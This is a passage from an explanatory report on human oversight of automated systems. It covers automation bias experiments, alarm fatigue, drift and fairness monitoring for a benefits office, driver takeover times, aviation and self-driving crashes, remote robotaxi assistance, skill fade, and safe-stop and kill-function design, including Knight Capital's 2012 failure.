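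The cases came from real patients, but no one's life depended on the answers, so clinicians on a ward might check more carefully, though they might also have less time. Expertise seems to reduce automation bias in some tasks, but a hospital or benefits office would be unwise to count on it.

### When the overseer has other goals

An overseer can notice a problem and still go along with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money based on how well one of the chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. Job applicants had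 added up numbers, and loan applicants had played a game in which borrowers decided how much to repay.

The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to use a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men and Germans. They told the generic AI group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, but this group still followed its AI's advice as readily as the fair AI group did.

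Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. But participants did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either system every time, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people often reduce accuracy when they work with an AI that performs better than they do.

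The professionals overruled the AI often enough to lose money, but they also accepted enough of its advice to pass on its discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but neither term covers both results.

Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest one reason a warning had so little effect. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they put their employer first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An employer that wants its staff to overturn discriminatory decisions therefore has to say so in its own rules and accept that this may go against its other interests.

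The participants were experienced, but they never met the applicants, and the work was only five minutes of adding up numbers. A real recruiter has more information and is affected by the result. She also has a boss, so the pressure to follow company policy could well be stronger than in the experiment.

### Judging before seeing the output

Overseers can protect themselves most directly against following a wrong recommendation by forming their own judgment before they see it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, participants answered before they received advice, and even members of the public switched to wrong advice in fewer than one in five cases. But the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so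 it does not show how much the order helped.

The disadvantage is that people may cling to a wrong first answer. A reviewer who has already written "award" may not reconsider when the system correctly points to an undeclared second job. The office could send such disagreements to a colleague who sees the file but isn't told which answer came from the system.

Judging a claim before seeing the system's recommendation adds little time if reviewers already read the whole file. A large increase would suggest that they have been skimming files in their six-minute reviews. A sensible compromise is to hide the recommendation only for proposed refusals and for the claims where the system is least certain.

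### Explanations and uncertainty

Explanations don't always help reviewers find an AI system's mistakes. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants who used the generic AI could see when being a man raised an applicant's grade, and they followed the AI anyway. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, Romeo and Conti's review found that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

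*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented information during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors. For a benefits reviewer, the most useful explanation is probably evidence she can check. "Income was the most important factor" gives her nothing to verify, but with "Average income €1,400, from these three payslips, under this rule", she can open the payslips and could find that one belongs to someone else.

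Displaying the system's uncertainty could direct overseers' attention to its weakest outputs. Some designs go further and withhold doubtful predictions. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by hiding all the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, from half of their clinicians and showing a message that the model "defers to you". Those clinicians' accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for those working without AI. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

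When the system withheld predictions, unnecessary treatments returned to about the level without AI (41%), but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. In this illness, missing a necessary treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

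The experiment also gave the method an advantage it would not have in practice, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A working system has to estimate this from its own confidence, which may be a poor guide, as Xu and colleagues found. If the benefits office withholds uncertain recommendations, the screen should show what remains for the reviewer to decide, such as "income not assessed: two payslips disagree", because a reviewer could take an empty box to mean there is no problem.

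People can respond sensibly to information about reliability. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the source of advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Members of the public changed their answers about equally often in both cases. It is easy to tell reviewers how well the system has performed on similar claims, but some will ignore this information unless someone teaches them how to use it.

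### Training on known errors

Training may reduce automation bias but cannot remove it. Its effect seems to depend on whether trainees find out that they have seen an error. In the annotation study, Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. Nobody had told the participants which of the first three were wrong, so those who saw the errors had little chance to learn from them.

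Reviewers should train on past claims with known answers and learn after each one whether they were right. The cases should include the errors people find hardest to spot, such as misapplied rules, and plenty of correct decisions that look suspicious. A course containing only errors could teach reviewers to object more often without making them better at distinguishing correct decisions from errors.

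Experience with similar tools may help too. When Jabbour and colleagues withheld the doubtful predictions, clinicians who had used such tools before did as well as they had without AI, while clinicians new to them still did worse. But the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with the tools may not have been the cause.

Recruiting sceptics as overseers may help less when the system is rarely wrong. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants on their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The more sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. They were still more accurate overall in this task, where more than half the outputs were wrong. In an office with an error rate of 2%, the extra rejections of correct figures could easily outweigh the extra errors caught.

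### Alarms and alarm fatigue

An office can add a second system that raises an alarm when a decision looks wrong, so that it doesn't rely on people to notice every error. But if too many of the alarms are false, people stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

Suppose a system makes 9,800 right decisions and 200 wrong ones a month, and an alarm goes off for 5% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. It produces 490 false alarms and 160 real ones, so about three out of four warnings are false. A reviewer who notices this may start to dismiss warnings unread. If she dismisses half of them at random, the alarm in effect detects 40% of errors instead of 80%. Something similar may have happened to Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests.

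*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in a US food benefit programme, assumes that 80% of warnings point to real errors. To reach that figure while detecting 80% of errors, the benefits office would need an alarm that goes off for only 0.4% of correct decisions. Few alarms are likely to be that selective. The office can reduce warnings by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm will then miss more errors, as a more reluctant reviewer does.

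The office should record how often each kind of warning is correct, and fix or remove the kinds that are nearly always false. It can also interrupt reviewers only for errors that someone must correct at once, and put the others on a daily list. Each warning should give a reason that a reviewer can check in seconds, such as "payslip name differs from claimant's name".

Even a good alarm can lead people to assume that a decision without a warning is right. In the food benefit simulation, 17 jurisdictions met the target when the AI detected 60% of the errors it could detect and staff reviewed only its warnings. When staff also carried out ordinary review of other cases, 25 met it. Even when the AI detected every error it could, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI couldn't detect some types of error. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but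 any alarm will miss some types of error, so someone still has to read claims that haven't been flagged.

### Designing the overseer's job

Most of these remedies depend on overseers still caring about the work after several months. Faas and colleagues asked participants what they would need, and their answers had four themes: a clear role, insight into how the AI reaches its results, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. Participants wanted to look for the system's known weaknesses and decide borderline cases rather than check everything.

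The researchers linked these answers to a model of good work called SMART, which stands for stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands. At the benefits office, reviewers might spend part of each day deciding claims themselves, discuss difficult cases together and learn what happened to the ones they overturned. Deciding claims by hand also keeps up the skills they need when they have to take over.

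The evidence for this is limited. Faas and colleagues studied 12 people's experiences and ideas, which cannot show that a more satisfying job leads overseers to catch more errors. But people who find checking pointless are unlikely to do it well for years, and varying the work costs little. Reducing the caseload costs more but probably matters more, because reviewers who have 15 seconds for each claim don't have time to open the payslips, however varied their work is.

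### Failures that only show across many cases

Reviewers can't detect some failures by reading individual files, however carefully they read. One is drift, in which a system becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its developers built it. If more claimants start working for delivery apps and have irregular incomes, the system's error rate may double from 2% to 4%. A reviewer who reads 65 claims a day would then see two or three wrong decisions instead of one or two, and would probably attribute the difference to a bad day.

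Unequal error rates are just as hard to see. Suppose 1,000 of the month's claimants are self-employed and the system gets 6% of their claims wrong, compared with about 1.6% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is still 2%. Similarly, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a single choice of a German man over an Italian woman could have had a good reason, so Gaudeul and colleagues could identify the discrimination only by analysing thousands of choices together.

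The office therefore needs charts as well as readers. The easiest charts to set up use data the office already has. If it normally refuses 20% of claims, it should see about 500 refusals among the 2,500 decisions it makes each week. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of 20, so under the common rule of three standard deviations, the office would investigate any week with fewer than 440 or more than 560 refusals. Real claims vary more than this because of seasons and local layoffs, so the office should adjust the limits to its own past weeks.

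A refusal rate can stay constant while the wrong people are refused, so the office also has to measure errors. It can do this with its monthly random sample of 300 decisions, which should contain about six errors. Two people decide each claim from the file without seeing the system's answer, and a third settles disagreements. If the office investigates whenever it finds 11 or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate doubles, the office has a 66% chance of noticing in the first month and an 88% chance within two months.

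Having two people review each claim takes 60 hours instead of 30, but a single review would be misleading. A reviewer who objects to 5% of correct decisions would report about 15 false errors in the sample, far more than the number of real errors.

The monthly sample is too small to compare groups, because it contains only about 30 self-employed claimants and fewer than two errors among them. A separate sample of 300 self-employed claimants should contain about 18 errors, compared with five if their error rate were the same as everyone else's. The office could draw a sample like this each quarter for the groups most at risk.

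The office also has to decide what would count as unfair because, as Langer and colleagues point out, nobody can detect unfairness without first choosing a standard. Equal refusal rates and equal error rates are both plausible standards, but they can conflict. If a larger share of self-employed claimants than of other claimants earn too much to qualify, the office can equalise refusal rates only by deciding some claims wrongly. For benefits, the rate of wrongful refusals among eligible people is probably the better standard, since it measures the harm that matters most to claimants.

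| What to chart | How often | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documents and unusual income figures | Daily | A broken link to the tax records or a change in a form |
| Refusals, overall and by group | Weekly | A fault in the system, or a real change in who is claiming |
| Errors in a random sample | Monthly | Drift |
| Overrides by reviewer and by claimant group | Monthly | Reviewers who have stopped checking, or who are adding a bias of their own |
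| Errors in separate samples of groups at risk | Quarterly | Unequal treatment that the overall figures hide |

Overrides belong on the list because people can discriminate even when the system doesn't. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's summary of the study, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and showing decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Reviewers who see this data could correct themselves before a manager has to step in.

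The office should take an extra sample whenever the provider updates the model or the law changes. It should also compare each result with those from a fixed period, such as the first months after it approved the system. If it recalculates the normal range every month from the latest figures, a slow drift in the error rate will move the limits too, and the chart may never show anything unusual.

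## Handing control back to a person in time

The benefits office has weeks to react to a slow drift in the error rate, but a driver whose car can no longer steer itself on a motorway may have only seconds to take over. She can do so safely only if she has enough time.

### The time budget

A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Together these four steps must take less time than the failure needs to do harm:

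**t(notice) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) < t(harm)**

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If the driver needs three seconds to take over, she travels about 83 metres before she brakes. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 55 metres, so she needs 138 metres in all. If an alarm sounds when a broken-down lorry is 150 metres ahead, she stops with 12 metres to spare. But if holding a phone delays her by another 1.33 seconds, she hits the lorry at about 68 km/h.

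Designers can also give her more time by having the car detect the lorry earlier or drive more slowly. At 60 km/h, she would need only 70 metres to take over in the same three seconds and then brake to a stop.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time ran from the warning, or the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

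The table shows what changed the average in experiments that directly compared two conditions. The figures for closed eyes and for sound warnings each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer |
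| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A warning with sound instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers with more time probably respond later because they use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that it is better to make sure drivers have enough time, and that a short takeover time is not necessarily a good design target.

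A designer can't rely on the average either, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Drivers who held a device took 3.61 seconds on average, already more than the three seconds in the example. The studies also left out people who never reacted, so the true average is probably longer.

Drivers may also take back the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. These studies measure the time until the driver's first action, so someone who swerves into an occupied lane may count as a fast responder. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time braked or steered quickly but dangerously. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after they resumed control. An alarm is enough to make a driver grab the wheel, but she still has to look around to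 find out what is in the next lane and why the system disengaged.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver looks away from the road (level 3 on the SAE scale). When the driver has to take over again, the system must warn her and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If she doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it normally may not begin to do so until ten seconds after the first warning.

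At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, and an earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues considered it adequate. Another review found that less than seven seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver. But Merat's drivers needed far longer than ten seconds to steer steadily.

Under the regulation, the car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, and it may begin stopping at once after a severe failure. It is sensible for the car to handle sudden dangers, provided it recognises them, because people react too slowly. Drivers can often manage more predictable situations, such as an approaching motorway exit.

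### The Uber test car in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe did not recognise the danger in time. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path, according to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finding quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, reconstructs the last moments.

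| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road. |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The system kept changing its classification of her. Each change reset its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's path. |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. |
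| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent. |
| 0.2 | The system warned the operator that the car was slowing down. |

The car was moving at about 40 mph (64 km/h), so it covered less than four metres between the warning and the impact. No driver could have taken over in that time. The operator had to notice the danger without help, and she was looking down towards her phone.

Uber had removed several protections that might have made up for this. It had disabled its own system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's software was driving. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

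The operator noticed the pedestrian too late, and the automated system did not brake in time either. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Fortune reported that Uber later told investigators its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

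### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots noticed at once, and one of the two co-pilots in the cockpit took the controls within seconds. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute later. It hit the Atlantic about four minutes and twenty seconds after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

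The co-pilot had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, he needed to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall.

The warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings, and it returned when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

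The handover failed because the crew did not understand the situation. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Taking the controls faster would not have helped, and may have made things worse, because the co-pilot acted before anyone knew what was wrong. The crew would have done better to hold a suitable pitch and engine power while they worked it out.

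### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis for the 737 MAX that pilots would respond to a fault almost immediately. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

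Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

The NTSB explained in a 2019 safety recommendation report why the assumption was unrealistic. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, that failure also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. Pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and before the first crash their manuals did not mention MCAS.

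The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. According to the Indonesian investigators, that crew took more than three minutes to identify the problem and cut the power to the motor that was lowering the nose.

The crews mainly failed to choose the right response from several that seemed to fit. The Ethiopian crew also could not complete the response. They cut the power to the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel to raise the nose. To get a realistic takeover time, a company therefore has to test ordinary operators with the whole failure, including every alarm it would set off.

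### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so the company that runs it relies on remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff do. Those that replied included Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks. Most said their staff advise the driving software but cannot drive the vehicle.

In its reply to the senator, Waymo said its agents do not watch the cars. The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, and an agent answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds. The car stays in control while it waits, often resolves the matter before the agent answers, and can reject the advice. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used it outside training.

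Tesla lets its staff do more. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Remote advice is far too slow for emergencies. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer, so it has to avoid collisions by itself. If nobody answers a request from an Aurora truck, the truck is supposed to pull over safely. Remote staff usually help only once the software detects that it needs help, rather than being in the loop for each manoeuvre or on the loop as continuous observers. They could not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

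Waymo refused to give the senator its ratio of agents to cars, but its published totals allow a rough estimate. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which works out to about 43 cars per agent. Some of those cars are parked, and agents take requests from a shared pool, so no agent is responsible for 43 cars.

An average also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. If 700 cars sent a request in the same minute and each took an agent 30 seconds, the last car would wait about five minutes for an answer. A robotaxi company should therefore staff for a citywide disruption, when cars may stop in traffic.

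*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. Those that disclosed the average signal delay between car and agent reported about 100 to 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established limit for remote advice. Waymo's median delay was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. That difference would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but it probably matters little when the car is waiting at an obstacle.

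A wrong answer from remote staff can be more dangerous than a slow one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence or had received outdated images. Since the agent was in Michigan, overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this car was waiting safely until a person's answer set it moving. For questions like this one, Waymo could let a single "yes" keep the car waiting but require two independent answers before it drives on.

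Remote staff are more useful once the immediate danger has passed. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries.

A new California law, SB 1246, distinguishes people who drive a car remotely from those who only advise it. From July 2028, remote drivers must be based in the United States and hold a US licence, as Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reports. The rules would probably cover Tesla's staff when they take direct control but not Waymo's advisers, even though the Austin case shows that an adviser can also put a car in the wrong place.

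### When skills fade

Even a person with enough time may no longer be able to do the task well, as Bainbridge warned. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology suggests that this could happen to doctors. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

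Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study does not prove that AI caused the drop. The researchers observed the centres before and after a change, with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the original rate, which would be strange if the AI helped and nothing else had changed.

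Three months also seems a short time for doctors to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times. They may instead have become less attentive without the highlights they had grown used to. This would still be bad for patients, but a hospital would need a different remedy, perhaps a reminder that the AI is off rather than practice to restore a lost skill.

Some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though most said they didn't practise it often. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. These tasks belong to the understanding and choosing steps of the time budget, and a pilot who only monitors has less reason to practise them.

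### Practice schedules

US airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. But a requirement based only on landings may maintain the skills that fade least. Pilots also need to practise diagnosing unexpected failures, which they can do safely in a simulator.

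At the benefits office, each reviewer could decide ten claims a week without seeing the system's recommendation. At six minutes each, this would take one hour of a roughly 30-hour working week, though deciding a claim from scratch may take longer. The ten should include a few unusual claims.

Practising without the system on real cases can harm people if the system is better than the person it assists. A hospital that switched off its AI for practice might miss adenomas that the AI would have found. It could instead hide the AI's highlights while the doctor searches and then, before the examination ends, show her anything she missed. It is unclear how much practice is enough, so the hospital should keep measuring how well its doctors do without help.

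The office also needs enough people to take over. Suppose it has three reviewers and the system fails for a week. About 2,500 claims arrive and the reviewers can handle at most 975, which leaves a backlog of at least 1,500 or so. An occasional day without the system would show the office how fast its staff work and whether claimants would still get their rent money on time.

### Who takes the blame

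When a takeover fails, the nearest person often gets the blame. In a 2019 article called Moral Crumple Zones, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation and the company behind it.

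Air France 447 was one of Elish's main examples. Many accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' errors more than the automation, which had left them with little practice and then returned control in a confusing situation.

The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash also supports her argument. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The 737 MAX is a partial counterexample, because investigators and lawmakers put much of the responsibility on Boeing.

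One reply to Elish is that clear duties can prevent harm even if people later assign the blame unfairly. An attentive operator would probably have had time to act in Tempe, so there was a point in telling someone to watch the road. The car would have been even more dangerous if Uber had given nobody that duty.

This is a good reason to assign duties, but it does not address Elish's complaint about fairness. A duty prevents harm only if the person can carry it out, and the company controls most of what she needs to do so. If Uber required its operator to watch the road, it also had to check that she was watching, give her breaks or a second person to work with, and make sure the car had working brakes as a backup.

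A company should therefore write down what the operator must do in each takeover, and how much warning, training and help she will get. It should then name a manager who has to show, through tests, that ordinary operators can take over in the time available. If the tests show that they can't, the company has to change the design so that the system can reach a safe state without the operator.

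## Stopping the system safely and giving emergency access

A company that cannot rely on an operator to take over needs a system that can stop by itself, and switching off the software may not make anyone safe. In October 2021, a test car from the robotaxi company Pony.ai crashed within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, hitting a road divider and a traffic sign, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 35 metres in that time. A diagnostic check had apparently mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position and shut the system down.

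### Safe states differ

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to halt in a safe state, but it leaves the provider to work out what that state is.

| System | If the software simply halts | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Orders it has already sent can still go through, and nobody manages the shares it holds | No new orders, open orders cancelled, and a trader in charge of the shares |
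| Car in traffic | It rolls on without a driver or blocks a lane | Parked out of traffic, with someone on the way to collect it |
| Insulin pump | The patient gets no insulin | A preset background dose and an alarm, unless her blood sugar is low |
| Benefits system in the middle of a payment run | Some claimants get their money and others don't | Every payment either complete or not started, with existing benefits continuing |

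For some systems, such as insulin pumps, no single state is always safe. People with type 1 diabetes need some insulin all the time, and pumps use a fast-acting kind that wears off within hours. If the pump stops overnight, the patient can become dangerously ill by morning, so automated pumps typically fall back on a preset background rate when the automatic control fails. But if the patient's blood sugar is already low, more insulin could make her lose consciousness, and the pump should pause. Choosing between the two requires a recent glucose reading, and a broken glucose sensor may be the reason the automatic control failed. In that case, an alarm has to wake the patient so that she can test her blood.

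Suppose the system at the benefits office is paying 3,000 housing benefits of €800 each and someone stops it after 1,800 payments. The other 1,200 claimants have no rent money, but if the system has not recorded which payments the bank accepted, running the batch again could pay 1,800 people twice, at a cost of €1.44 million. The office can prevent the double payments by giving each payment a unique reference and having the bank reject any reference it has already processed.

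ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) treats control in a similar way. It covers how well a controller can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, and the cost of transferring control. In these terms, stopping is a move to another state, and someone has to be able to see whether the system reached it. The controller can be a human or another external agent, according to iTeh Standards (2024), which sells the document. A deployer that wants a human to be in charge of stopping the system therefore has to write that down separately.

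### Five decisions about the stop

The benefits office first has to decide what the stop button stops. It could hold back one letter, pause all refusals or shut down the whole system. A narrow stop keeps more of the service running, but staff can use it only if they know where the fault is. The office could give them 15 minutes to find it and require them to stop the next larger part if they haven't found it by then.

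The second decision is who may stop the system and whether they need permission. If the safe state really is safe, a needless stop does little harm, so many people should be able to stop the system without asking. Far fewer should be able to restart it. For example, any reviewer at the office might pause refusals for a day, but only the head of claims or her deputy could extend the pause. Stopping renewals should be harder, because claimants depend on that money. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

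Third, the stop has to work when the system or the network is down. A button on the system's own screen is useless if the screen has frozen. The office could arrange for the bank to hold every payment file until someone in the finance department releases it, so that finance can stop payments even if the claims system no longer responds. Designers often send a remote machine a regular signal and have it go to its safe state when the signal stops. This protects against a lost connection, but a brief network fault can stop every machine at once.

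Fourth, someone must decide in advance what happens to unfinished actions. The system can complete them, cancel them or hold them for a person to check. The office would probably complete payments that a caseworker has already approved and hold refusal letters it has not yet sent.

Finally, the office needs a fallback for a full stop, because its three reviewers would fall behind within days. A simple one, such as continuing existing benefits at the last approved rate, gives the reviewers time. It also makes people more willing to use the stop button. A manager who knows that stopping the system will leave thousands of people without rent money will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

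### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital left a faulty trading system running for about 45 minutes while its staff looked for the fault, and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a mistake made several days earlier.

A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg. Knight had also moved Power Peg's share counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it no longer stopped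 when an order was complete.

From 212 customer orders, the server generated millions of new ones, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Staff had clues but could not tell what to switch off. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not review them. After the opening, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account, but it held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

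The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so further customer orders activated it there too.

Knight's staff reasonably suspected the new code, since trouble on the day new code goes into use usually points to that code, but they should not have tested their guess on a live market. They could have disconnected the whole order system first and looked for the cause afterwards, but they had no procedures for such an incident. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Disconnecting the system would have interrupted about 1% of all US share trading, which may help explain why nobody wanted to do it on a hunch.

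Stopping the orders did not end Knight's problem either. The company still had to sell about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want, and buy back about $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Kill functions and limits in market rules

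The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight's system failed. It requires brokers to have controls that keep orders from reaching the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an inappropriate price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule does not explicitly require a kill function, which immediately stops trading or cancels orders.

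The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, information that Knight's staff badly needed. EU rules also require exchanges to be able to cancel a firm's orders at the firm's request, in case its own systems have failed.

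The EU regulation also requires limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages, and real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. After a trading strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, it must switch off until a designated employee turns it on again. This last control seems well suited to a fault like Power Peg.

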